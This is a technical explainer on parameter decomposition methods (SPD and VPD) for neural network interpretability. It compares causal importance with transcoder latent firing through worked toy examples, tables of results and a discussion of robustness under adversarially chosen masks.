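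Now suppose the predictor gives subcomponent 3 an importance of 0.2. With the same $r$, its mask is 0.36 and the third output becomes 0.28 instead of 0. Training on this error raises the importance. A draw of $r$ above 0.375 does not expose the mistake, because the mask is then above 0.5 and the output does not change. SPD relies on many training steps to catch such mistakes, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per step was enough.

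The penalty applies to $g$, not the read-out. In this example, with $p=1$ and $\beta=1$, it is $1+0+0.5=1.5$. It would be the same if the read-out of subcomponent 2 fell from 0.8 to zero or rose to 0.99. Halving a subcomponent's read vector and doubling its write vector does not lower the penalty either, because the mask multiplies the whole product.

This also means that the penalty does not shrink the subcomponents, whereas APD's simplicity term shrinks its components by penalising their size. In toy networks that store features in superposition, APD recovered weights at about 0.9 of their true length, while SPD came within about 1% of the true length.

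The exponent $p$ can be larger than 1 here, which would not work for a penalty on activations. With $p=2$, a latent with an activation of 2 would have a penalty of 4, but two copies with activations of 1 would have a total penalty of only 2, so training would favour duplicates. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves doubles the causal-importance penalty, because both halves are needed. Larger exponents make training easier, while smaller ones bring the penalty closer to a count. The adversarial version of the method (VPD) therefore starts with $p=2$ and gradually reduces it to 0.4.

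The active count still depends on $\beta$, which sets how much output error is acceptable in exchange for a lower penalty. In the toy network with 100 inputs, setting $\beta$ too low let a single input make many subcomponents important, while setting it too high pushed the importances of needed subcomponents well below 1 and output errors grew. Bushnaq and colleagues describe $\beta$ as needing much less precise tuning than APD's $k$, but in their later work on a language model they list it among the settings that need the most tuning.

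### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks measure the average damage from removing unneeded pieces, but the strict condition applies to every combination of them. The difference becomes very large when there are many pieces. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, in equal numbers, so that they cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, because most of the changes also cancel, but removing only the 5,000 negative pieces changes it by 50.

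VPD searches for such combinations. The masks follow the same formula, but an optimisation algorithm called the adversary adjusts $r$ to maximise the KL divergence between the masked and original outputs. It cannot affect a piece whose importance is 1, because $r$ doesn't change that piece's mask. In the worked example with the mistaken importance of 0.2, the adversary would set $r$ to 0 for subcomponent 3 and find the largest possible error, 0.6.

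A thorough search at every training step would take too much computing time. VPD instead keeps the adversary's values of $r$ from one step to the next and improves them three times per step. The texts change at each step, which makes it hard to tune these values to the peculiarities of any one text. VPD also keeps the random masks and gives them the same weight as the adversarial ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the random masks stop training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst cases to the detriment of ordinary ones. When they removed only the adversary from training, the decomposition's predictions were much worse at low values of $r$, where little of the unneeded pieces remains.

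The unneeded pieces also include a remainder. The rank-one subcomponents never add up to the original matrix $W$ exactly, so VPD defines a Delta component for each matrix,

$$\Delta=W-\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

which makes the sum exact. The Delta component can have any rank, so it could in principle contain a great deal of the network's computation. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at 0, lets both kinds of mask remove it and adds a penalty on its size. In the finished decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model, leaving out all the Delta components increased the cross-entropy loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

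VPD has one more new term, a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed, which affects how broad the subcomponents become.

### The network that predicts importance

In SPD, the predictor for each subcomponent is a network, usually with 16 neurons, whose only input is the subcomponent's read-out. It can learn a rule such as "needed when the read-out is above 0.5", which is much like the threshold of a transcoder latent. But it has no information about what the rest of the model does, so Bushnaq and colleagues expected that it might mark some subcomponents as needed when later layers make them irrelevant.

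VPD uses a single predictor for the whole language model. The predictor is an eight-layer transformer, twice as deep as the language model. At each token position, it receives the activations that enter all 24 weight matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and outputs 38,912 importances. Based on its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model.

The predictor also takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the position in question. This is reasonable because VPD requires the model's predictions to stay the same at every position. A piece that acts on the name "Maria" may matter only because the model has to predict a pronoun ten tokens later. The causal importance of a piece can therefore depend on later text, unlike the firing of a transcoder latent.

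Such a powerful predictor raises the question of whether causal importance describes the model or the predictor. The strict condition does not involve a predictor. Given a decomposition and a set of importances, anyone can apply masks and check whether the model's output changes. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any method of predicting importance is therefore acceptable in theory. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, where a very expressive encoder could detect features that the model does not represent.

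In VPD, the predictor can guarantee that a piece stays on but not that it is off, because $r$ may keep it. A predictor that could control both might find a combination that gives the right output for reasons unrelated to how the model works. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on masks equal to the importances makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial and reveals little about the model. How well the importances describe the model therefore depends on how accurate the reconstruction stays across different choices of $r$.

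This test never checks whether a piece with an importance of 1 is needed, because the piece's mask is always 1 and training never removes it. Only the penalty pushes its importance down. If the predictor cannot distinguish inputs that need a piece from inputs that don't, the importance will tend to stay high on both. VPD's importances are above zero for an average of 205 subcomponents per token position, out of the 9,972 that the decomposition uses at all. A better predictor might give a lower average for the same subcomponents.

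Researchers can test the other direction by removing pieces that the predictor marks as important. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with a prompt where the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >". The model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent reduced this to 0.158, removing another instead reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. Most of the lost probability went to other closing symbols. These two subcomponents clearly matter, but they made the two largest direct contributions to the answer, so this test is weak evidence about the typical piece with a high importance.

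To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues started from the predictor's importances and optimised them again for this one prediction, leaving the subcomponents unchanged. Only 14 subcomponents remained in the circuit. Many pieces that the model needs for its full set of predictions are irrelevant to a single token, so importance also depends on which output we want to preserve. The circuit of 14 comes from using the importances as masks, which is closer to the simple test than to the strict one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the full circuit as far more intricate. The procedure also can keep only pieces that the predictor had already assigned an importance above zero, so it cannot restore a piece that was wrongly assigned zero.

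The subcomponents vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from five random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The matched subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the same network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Causal importance, which the predictor only estimates, is best understood as a fact about the model relative to a particular decomposition, a chosen output and a tolerance for error.

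### How robust a decomposition should be

Under the strict condition, the choice of $r$ should make no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how closely this holds for their language model, leaving out the Delta components.

| Masks | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| $r=1$, every subcomponent kept in full | 2.72 |
| $r$ drawn at random | 2.84 |
| $r=0$, each mask equal to its importance | 2.99 |

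The simple test also holds only roughly. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero in full and removing the rest gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This is a real drop in quality, although text generated with most of these masks still resembles the original model's.

The adversary does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on 128 sequences of 512 tokens and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that assigned the same probability to all 50,277 tokens could not have a divergence above 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked model is worse than one that guesses uniformly. The adversary does this without removing anything that the predictor marked as fully needed, so the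 decomposition does not satisfy the strict condition as written.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a model with more circuits than neurons, each idle circuit adds a little interference, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted adversary can remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, as in the example where the output changed by 50. To prevent this, we would have to count almost every circuit as needed on almost every input, and the decomposition would no longer simplify anything. They accept that idle circuits contribute slightly to the computation, but this contribution becomes important only under very unusual combinations of removals, and leaving these circuits out makes the description much shorter.

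They therefore want the adversary to find systematic faults, which affect many texts, and to ignore coincidences in a single text. Suppose someone tries to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces it needs for that subject. If the decomposition has a systematic fault, the edit could damage the model on many unrelated texts. If the only danger is a finely tuned combination of removals, the edit is unlikely to remove that exact combination, and any damage would probably be limited to a few texts. So in their evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of $r$ for all 128 sequences.

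This is a good argument against demanding complete robustness, but it does not fully explain the measured failure. The adversary reached a KL divergence of 25.3 even though it had to use the same values for every sequence, which should have made it hard to exploit interference specific to one text. Some of the damage may come from small contributions that have the same sign in most texts and so add up even with shared values, and some from real faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable.

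Part of the strictness may also come from testing subcomponents separately. If two rank-one subcomponents always work together as one component, a researcher would keep or remove them together. The adversary can remove just one, which may change the output even when removing both would not. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into components only after training, so the groups cannot constrain the adversary during training. They do not know how much difference this makes.

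Explanations of individual texts can be combined into an explanation of the model only if the decomposition has some robustness. Suppose one set of pieces reproduces the model's output on one text, and another set does so on a second text. If the decomposition is robust enough, a model with both sets will give the right output on both texts, and we can keep adding sets to cover more of the model's behaviour. Otherwise, adding the pieces for the second text may make the output on the first text wrong. The output on each text therefore has to remain correct when we add combinations of pieces needed on other texts, which is a much weaker requirement than remaining correct under every possible combination.

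Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness this takes. The number of steps in the adversary's search is not a natural measure, since a better algorithm could do the same damage in fewer steps. They suggest judging a decomposition by the removals that people are likely to make in practice, and directing the adversary towards combinations of pieces that are needed on other texts in the same batch. They also propose replacing the single importance value with a scale. A short description of the model's computation would then include only the most influential pieces, and longer descriptions would add weaker pieces until they recovered the original output.

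## When firing and being needed agree, and when they do not

On many inputs, the latents that fire match the weight pieces the network needs one for one. On those inputs, the transcoder's threshold and the test of influence on the output leave out the same interference.

### One input under both tests

Five feature directions arranged as a pentagon in a plane make a convenient test case. A layer reads each feature back by taking the inner product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU. We can describe this layer as a transcoder with five latents, or split its weight matrix into five rank-one pieces, each reading one direction and writing to one output. Suppose only the first feature is present, at full strength. Its neighbours in the pentagon are the second and fifth.

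| Part | Read-out | Latent's activation | Piece's contribution | Network's output | Output without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

One latent fires and one piece is needed, so the active count is 1 under both criteria. Latent 2 writes nothing because its threshold removes the read-out of 0.31. Piece 2 has no threshold, so it writes 0.31, which the network's bias and ReLU then remove. Scaling pieces 2 to 5 by any masks between 0 and 1 leaves all five outputs unchanged, so these labels also satisfy the strict condition.

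Firing and being needed agree here only if the network's bias is negative enough. With a bias of −0.2, the layer would output 0.80 for the first feature and 0.11 for each of its neighbours. A transcoder whose latents fire only above 0.31 would still have an active count of 1, with an error of 0.11 in two outputs. Removing piece 2 or piece 5 would now change the network's output, so the network needs three pieces under the strict condition. SPD relaxes this condition in training, giving a piece a low importance if the resulting error adds less to the loss than the importance penalty would. Both methods therefore allow some error, but a transcoder can remove interference that the network passes on.

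### Read-out and causal importance

In their work on a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues describe each subcomponent by two quantities. One is its causal importance, and the other is its read-out multiplied by the length of its write vector:

$$a_c=\|u_c\|\,(v_c^\top x).$$

The scaled read-out $a_c$ includes the factor $\|u_c\|$ because the length of the read vector alone is arbitrary. With this factor, $|a_c|$ is the length of the vector that the piece writes. The scaled read-out depends only on the activations that enter one matrix, whereas causal importance also depends on what the rest of the network does with the result.

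A read-out of zero normally means that the network does not need the piece. If $v_c^\top x=0$, the piece contributes $m_c\times 0\times u_c=0$ for every mask $m_c$, so removing it changes nothing. But a nonzero read-out does not mean that the network needs the piece. Piece 2 of the pentagon, for example, has a positive read-out, and the network does not need it. The size of the read-out is also an unreliable guide to how much a piece matters, because removing the piece changes its own matrix's output by a vector of length $|a_c|$, but later layers may amplify that change or remove it.

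The argument about zero read-outs assumes that the incoming activation $x$ stays the same. The strict condition also allows removals in earlier layers, which can change $x$. Suppose that piece A in an early layer contributes 1 to the output and also keeps the read-out of a later piece B at zero. If we remove A, B's read-out rises to 1 and B supplies the missing contribution. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the output is

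$$m_A+m_B(1-m_A).$$

This equals 1 whenever $m_A=1$ or $m_B=1$, so the strict condition holds whether we label A as needed and B as unneeded or the reverse. B can therefore have a causal importance of 1 on an input where its read-out is zero.

Researchers have reported this kind of compensation in language models and call it self-repair. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that it makes causal importance differ from the usual notion of causal dependence. With the first set of labels, A is causally important, but the output does not depend on A in the usual sense, because removing A alone leaves the output at 1.

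### Suppressed, redundant and cancelling parts

Three small cases show how the two counts can differ. In each, some parts add numbers to the input of a single unit in a later layer, and the network's output is that unit's response to the total, $s$. Every part has a positive activation or read-out, so they all count as firing.

| Case | Numbers written | Unit's response | Output | Parts that fire | Parts needed |
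|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.1 | $\text{ReLU}(s-0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 and 1 | $\min(s,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancelling | 1 and −1 | $s$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the suppressed case, the part writes 0.1 into a unit that responds only above 0.5. The response is zero with or without the part, so the part fires but is not needed.

This result can change even when the part's own read-out stays the same. Suppose that on another input, other parts add 0.45 to the same unit. The total is then 0.55 and the response is 0.05. Removing the part that writes 0.1 reduces the response to zero. A predictor that receives only this part's read-out, like the one in SPD, cannot distinguish the two inputs, so it must either overstate the part's importance on the first or understate it on the second.

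Suppression can also come from another part. Suppose that one part writes 2 and another writes −3 into a unit that applies ReLU. The total is −1, so the response is zero. We can remove any fraction of the first part without changing this, so its importance is 0 even though it writes a large number. The second part has to keep the total from rising above zero when the first is present in full:

$$2-3m\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\tfrac23 .$$

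Its importance is therefore about 0.67. If we removed both parts together, the response would still be zero. The second part matters only because the strict condition lets us remove it while leaving the first in place.

The redundant case has no unique answer. With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the response is $\min(m_1+m_2,\,1)$, which stays at 1 if the importances satisfy

$$g_1+g_2\ge 1 .$$

When two parts fire and either alone would be enough, we can assign all the importance to the first, all of it to the second, or 0.5 to each. An experimenter who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, while a count of firing parts gives 2.

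The answer with the lowest importance penalty $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$ depends on $p$. With $p=1$, all three answers have a penalty of 1. With $p=2$, sharing has a penalty of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, compared with 1 for choosing a single part. With $p=0.4$, the penalty for sharing rises to about 1.52, so choosing a single part gives the lower penalty. Because VPD lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training, the penalty would first favour sharing and later favour a single part. It would still not determine which part, and the choice could depend on the random starting values.

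A redundant part may disappear from the decomposition if its importance is zero on every input, because training can then move its weights into the Delta component. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that decomposes only the mechanisms that act on a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in one remainder per matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a fraction of the redundant mechanisms may be enough to recreate the model's behaviour, so that training loses the others. This problem is also unsolved for full decompositions, but they suspect that it is worse in their method because the remainder absorbs whatever is inactive.

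Deleting the visible part of a mechanism would not erase a behaviour that has a hidden backup. In the example, the response stays at 1 after this deletion. One of Vigouroux and Sharkey's edits shows no sign of such a backup. They deleted the subcomponents that a 12-layer language model used specifically to complete "import numpy as" with "np", and the model completely lost this ability, which a full backup in the rest of the model would have preserved. However, they describe short memorised sequences like this one as relatively easy to remove, so the result may not carry over to broader knowledge.

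In the cancelling case, the response is $m_1-m_2$, which has to stay at zero. If either importance is below 1, we can reduce that part alone and change the response, so the network needs both parts. Firing and causal importance agree here. The simple test gives a different answer, because removing the two parts together also leaves the response at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly count both parts as causally important in this case.

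Whether that count is right depends on whether the parts belong together. If they were a single component, they would share a mask and have an importance of zero. But suppose one part detects a plural noun and raises the probability of "are", while the other detects a singular noun and lowers that probability. On a sentence with both nouns, their effects might cancel out. Both parts then contribute to the model's answer, and a description that left them out would not show how the model reached it.

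### One piece for both signs

Two pieces of the same matrix that write in exactly opposite directions can merge into one:

$$u\,v_1^\top-u\,v_2^\top=u\,(v_1-v_2)^\top .$$

The merged piece still has rank one. Suppose that $v_1$ and $v_2$ each detect one feature. The merged read-out is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and zero if both are, in which case the network does not need the piece. The numbers of needed pieces in these three cases are 1, 1 and 2 without merging and 1, 1 and 0 with it, so the importance penalty favours merging. Cancelling pairs are therefore more likely to remain unmerged when their pieces are in different matrices, or write in different directions that a later layer combines.

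The parameter decomposition uses one merged piece for both positive and negative read-outs, whereas a transcoder needs two ReLU latents, one for each sign. Only one of the two latents fires at a time, so both methods have one active part on each of these inputs. Two methods can therefore have the same active count but divide the same computation differently.

If the read-out measures a single quantity, such as how positive or negative a film review is, one piece is a more natural description. If the two signs have unrelated meanings, the single piece is polysemantic and the two latents are easier to understand. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that certain subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the read-out was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

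They also describe a theoretical construction, called ping-pong superposition, in which the same problem affects more than two computations. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source neurons or the same target neurons. The sum of the eight pieces in a group is also a rank-one piece, and the network needs it exactly when it needs any of the eight. The importance penalty is the same for the merged pieces as for the original 64, so it does not favor keeping the circuits separate. Partly for this reason, VPD also penalizes how often the network needs each piece.

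The sign also matters for interpreting subcomponents. To determine whether two attention subcomponents increase or decrease attention when they act together, Bushnaq and colleagues take the sign of each one's average read-out over the tokens where it is causally important. This is informative when a subcomponent's read-outs mostly share one sign, but if both signs are about equally common, the average may be close to zero and its sign almost arbitrary.

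### Conditions for agreement

The two criteria should agree when each feature has a single direction, occurs on few inputs and has its own computation. Interference must also be weak enough for the network's thresholds to remove, no two parts can do the same job, and each part's own read-out must determine whether it is needed. A linear map that acts on almost every input does not meet these conditions, because all of it is needed nearly all the time.

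The toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues comes close to meeting them. It compresses an input $x$ with a matrix $W$ and then tries to recover it:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Most entries of $x$ are zero on any input, and the others are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. Braun and colleagues take the model's true mechanisms to be matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. The mechanism for feature $c$ reads only $x_c$, so its read-out in the first multiplication is exactly zero when the feature is absent. These read-outs are never negative, so the question of sign does not arise. The second multiplication, by $W^\top$, produces interference like that in the pentagon, and the bias and ReLU remove most of it.

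Researchers have tested two versions of the model, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and the other with 40 features in 10. The direction score in the table is the average cosine similarity between each column of $W$ and the best-matching column in the decomposition. The length ratio is the length of that matching column divided by the length of the column of $W$. Both would be 1 for a perfect decomposition.

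| Method | Features | Dimensions | Direction score | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 5 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| APD | 40 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| SPD | 5 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| SPD | 40 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods recovered the directions almost perfectly. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could not have done so because it finds at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which would be 2 for the smaller model. SPD had 20 subcomponents for that model and used five, one for each feature. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

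The scores are stronger evidence for SPD than for APD. A single component equal to $W$ would contain every column and score 1 on both measures without separating any features. This can't happen in SPD because each subcomponent has rank one, so all its columns lie along one line and features with different directions need different subcomponents. For APD, the better evidence is Braun and colleagues' plot of the individual components, which shows that each one corresponds to a single feature in the smaller model.

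Braun and colleagues found that APD was very brittle on the smaller model, where they had to calculate attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original. They blame interference from the large overlaps between five directions in a plane, and suspect that the same noise contributed to the shortened columns. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result from different random starting points. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a harder variant with an identity matrix between the two multiplications. SPD again recovered the columns of $W$, with a direction score of 1.000, but APD failed to find the true mechanisms.

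These experiments compare parameter decomposition with a known answer, not with a trained transcoder. They still relate to firing because the second half of the model, $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$ with $h=Wx$, is already a transcoder with one latent per feature. Its encoder is $W^\top$, and its decoder passes each activation to its own output. With a bias of −0.31 and one feature present at full strength, that feature's latent fires and the network needs only the corresponding piece. At a strength of 0.2, the latent doesn't fire, and removing the piece has no effect because the output is already zero.

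Firing and being needed can disagree when features occur together. Suppose the first and third features of the pentagon are both present at full strength. Their directions have an overlap of −0.81, so each reads as only 0.19, which the bias reduces to zero. The second direction lies between them and overlaps with each by 0.31, so it reads as 0.62 and produces an output of 0.31. Only the second feature's latent fires, even though that feature is absent. But the model uses $W$ twice, so it needs three pieces to produce this output. Pieces 1 and 3 store the two features that are present, and piece 2 turns the resulting interference into an output. Sparse inputs make such combinations rare but do not change the result when one occurs.

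### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

Cao and colleagues connect the two methods with an exact formula. They write the output of a decomposed weight matrix as

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c(x)\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c ,$$

where $g_c(x)$ is a gate that determines whether piece $c$ takes part. If the gate is 1 when the read-out is above zero and 0 otherwise, each term becomes

$$\text{ReLU}(v_c^\top x)\,u_c .$$

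This is the contribution of a transcoder latent that reads $v_c$ and writes $u_c$. A piece with a read-out of 3 writes $3u_c$, while a piece with a read-out of −2 writes nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore describe a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, which they call a PD Transcoder. This lets researchers apply transcoder training techniques to weight matrices.

The formula omits biases for simplicity, but they affect which pieces are on. In the pentagon with only the first feature present, three read-outs are above zero, so this gate would turn on three pieces instead of one. Raising the gate's threshold to 0.31 would turn off the two neighbours, but piece 1 would then write its full read-out of 1, like a JumpReLU latent, instead of 0.69. The BatchTopK rule in Cao and colleagues' experiments doesn't weaken activations either, so the correspondence is closer for these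 newer designs than for the original transcoders.

The mapping does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights. For example, a layer with one input, one output and a weight of 1 computes $y=x$. A ReLU transcoder reproduces this layer exactly with two latents, one that reads and writes with a weight of 1 and another that reads and writes with a weight of −1. As weight pieces, however, both equal 1, because $(-1)\times(-1)=1$, so they add up to 2, twice the layer's real weight.

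The same example fails the test that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. On an input of 3, the first gate is on and the second is off, which gives the correct output of 3. Leaving the second piece in should make no difference if it is unneeded, but its read-out is −3 and its write weight is −1, so it adds another 3 and the output becomes 6. Labelling both pieces as needed doesn't help, because the output would then always be 6. A single piece with a weight of 1 passes both tests.

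Cao and colleagues tried training the recast transcoder with these two requirements. They added a penalty for failing to match the original weights and, separately, a version of the random masks that sometimes turns gated-off pieces back on. They could not add VPD's adversarial masks without substantially changing the design. The added requirements generally made results worse on their measures, so their own method omits them. Its gates identify a set of pieces that reproduces one matrix's output when all other pieces are off. This resembles the simple test, but applied to that matrix's output instead of the whole model's, so a piece can have a gate of 1 even if later layers suppress its effect.

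The mapping also applies to one weight matrix at a time, while most transcoders approximate a whole MLP layer, which has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. A transcoder latent writes directly to the layer's outputs, whereas a subcomponent of the first MLP matrix writes to the layer's neurons. The latents of an ordinary transcoder therefore have no original weights to add up to. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, for example, the latents' products $u_cv_c^\top$ would sum to a 768 × 768 matrix, and the MLP contains no such matrix.

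guydar's blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* suggests another way to bring in the nonlinear function, based on the gates already present in the MLP layers of Meta's Llama models. Each neuron multiplies two read-outs of the input, $p$ and $q$, and scales the product by $\text{sigmoid}(p)$, a number between 0 and 1. The layer therefore looks like a sum of fixed pieces with input-dependent gates, much like SPD. However, with every gate at 1, the pieces add up to a bilinear MLP instead of the original layer. The gates are also far from sparse, since the sigmoid is 0.5 when $p$ is zero and still 0.12 when $p$ is −2. The post proposes starting SPD training from the existing weights, but reports no experiments.

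## When causal importance keeps fewer and broader mechanisms

Feature splitting is the main reason to expect the two criteria to produce dictionaries of different sizes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a sparse autoencoder whose "math" latent splits into "algebra" and "geometry" latents as the dictionary grows. The paper also finds that this splitting is not robust, so a larger dictionary may not divide a broad feature cleanly. Transcoders split features too, but researchers who work on parameter decomposition argue, starting from the simplest possible layer, that their methods should not.

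### A linear map with nothing to split

Braun and colleagues imagine a network in which one layer applies a linear map in $d$ dimensions to text data. The layer treats every input by the same rule, so it has no separate cases to discover. Researchers could still train ever larger transcoders on it, with latents that respond to ever narrower sets of inputs, and both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty would keep falling. Braun and colleagues argue that the best solution under parameter decomposition is a single $d$-dimensional component. Extra components would not help, because they would make the total differ from the original weights. They conclude that a component is more like a step in the network's algorithm than a representation of some property of the input.

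A two-dimensional example is enough to check this. The layer returns its input unchanged, and the data are four unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. A transcoder can have one latent per input, which reads and writes that input's direction and fires only if its read-out is above 0.8. Because neighbouring directions have a dot product of only 0.71, exactly one latent fires on each input and reproduces it without error, so the active count is 1. Three ReLU latents along the axes (one for each sign of the first coordinate and one for the second) could also reproduce every input, but two would fire on each diagonal input, so the average active count would be 1.5.

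Dividing further lowers the maximum squared error while the active count stays at 1. If the inputs come from every angle and only the best-matching latent fires, eight evenly spaced latents leave an error of at most 0.15, and 64 leave at most 0.0024.

The obvious way to split the layer's weight matrix is into two pieces, each copying one coordinate. The network needs one piece on the inputs at 0 and 90 degrees and both on the diagonals, so it needs 1.5 pieces on average. An unneeded piece has a read-out of exactly zero here, so no choice of masks causes any error.

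Now suppose we try to imitate the transcoder, with one rank-one piece $d_id_i^\top$ for each input direction $d_i$. These pieces add up to twice the identity matrix:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}d_id_i^\top=2I .$$

We add a residual piece, $-I$, to restore the sum. On each input, we label only the matching piece as needed. Keeping that piece alone gives exactly the right output, and the active count is 1. The five pieces also add up to the original weights, so the sum requirement on which Braun and colleagues rest their argument does not exclude this decomposition.

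The masks do exclude it. On the input at 0 degrees, the piece at 90 degrees has a read-out of zero, the pieces at 45 and 135 degrees write $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\ -0.5)$, and the residual writes $(-1,\ 0)$. If the masks on the two neighbouring pieces are $a$ and $b$ and the mask on the residual is $m$, the squared error is

$$\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}-m\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big)^2=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)+m^2-m(a+b).$$

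For masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the square of a mask averages $\tfrac13$ and the product of two different masks averages $\tfrac14$. The expected error is therefore $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. One of the worst choices of masks keeps both neighbours and removes the residual, which doubles the output to $(2,\ 0)$. The squared error is then 1, the same as if the layer's output were zero. The other three inputs give the same numbers by symmetry.

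| Decomposition | Parts | Average active count | Error, needed parts only | Expected error, random masks | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four thresholded latents | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two axis-aligned pieces | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces and a residual, one labelled as needed | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| The same five pieces, four labelled as needed | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has the labels that would make the five pieces pass: the matching piece, its two neighbours and the residual. That is many more than the two axis-aligned pieces need. The latents in the top row pass trivially, because a latent that does not fire writes nothing. Scaling it by a mask can't change the output, however finely we divide the dictionary.

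Causal importance therefore favours two pieces where the transcoder has four latents. This makes the dictionary smaller, but does not always reduce the number of mechanisms per input. Here the network needs an average of 1.5 pieces per input, compared with one latent.

The criterion also does less to determine which two pieces to choose. Turning both pieces by 45 degrees leaves the count at 1.5, while turning them by 22.5 degrees raises it to 2. If the inputs came from every angle, the network would need both pieces on almost every input however we turned them, so the importance penalty would determine the number of pieces but not their directions.

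### One component for every data point

Bushnaq and colleagues construct an extreme version of the same trick. For every data point $x$, they add a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$ on its own. This component has an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. A final component, with an importance of 0 on every input, equals the original weights minus all the other components, so the full set still sums to the original weights.

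This decomposition reproduces every training output with an active count of 1. But anyone could construct it from the network's outputs, using the weights only for the final subtraction. It is a lookup table, so it would not generalize to new text and reveals nothing about how the network works.

The lookup table meets the requirements of low rank, a low count and parameter faithfulness. Like the decomposition into expert networks, it fails only under the strict condition. In the one-weight network $y=2x$, a table for 1,000 data points consists of 1,000 copies of the weight 2 and a last component of −1,998. On the input 3, one copy alone gives the correct output of 6, but removing only the last component gives 6,000.

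A transcoder with a separate latent for every data point is the corresponding extreme, and standard transcoder training has no safeguard against it. The latent that memorised a repeated vector in Olah's toy model was a small example of this.

The strict condition is only as effective as the search for bad masks, and VPD's finished decomposition meets it only roughly. The argument rules out an outright lookup table, because its errors would be enormous. It doesn't rule out mild specialisation, where a few narrow pieces cause errors small enough to persist through training.

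### Pieces that the network needs together

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the linear-map argument on the toy model of superposition with an identity matrix in the middle. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, SPD split the compressing matrix $W$ into five pieces but the identity into only two. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, SPD split the identity into only 10 pieces, again equal to its rank.

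Both matrices handle the same five features, but they split into different numbers of pieces because their inputs differ. $W$ is applied to the raw input, where every feature has its own coordinate, so a piece for one feature has a read-out of zero when only another feature is present. The identity is applied to the plane into which $W$ maps the features, where every pair of feature directions overlaps. Five pieces along the directions of a regular pentagon would add up to 2.5 times the identity, so they would need a residual of −1.5 times the identity. Applying masks would reveal that residual, as it did in the example with four inputs.

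A larger case is the one-layer toy network that computes $x+\text{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 inputs with 50 neurons. SPD divided the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, but divided the output matrix into only 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a single input at a strength of 0.75, the network needed one subcomponent of the first matrix but many of the second. They concluded that all 50 output subcomponents belong to a single component of rank 50, which carries the whole layer's output back to the rest of the network. Individually, these subcomponents look like noise because they don't line up with any particular input. This does not matter if the network always uses them together, since only their sum has any effect.

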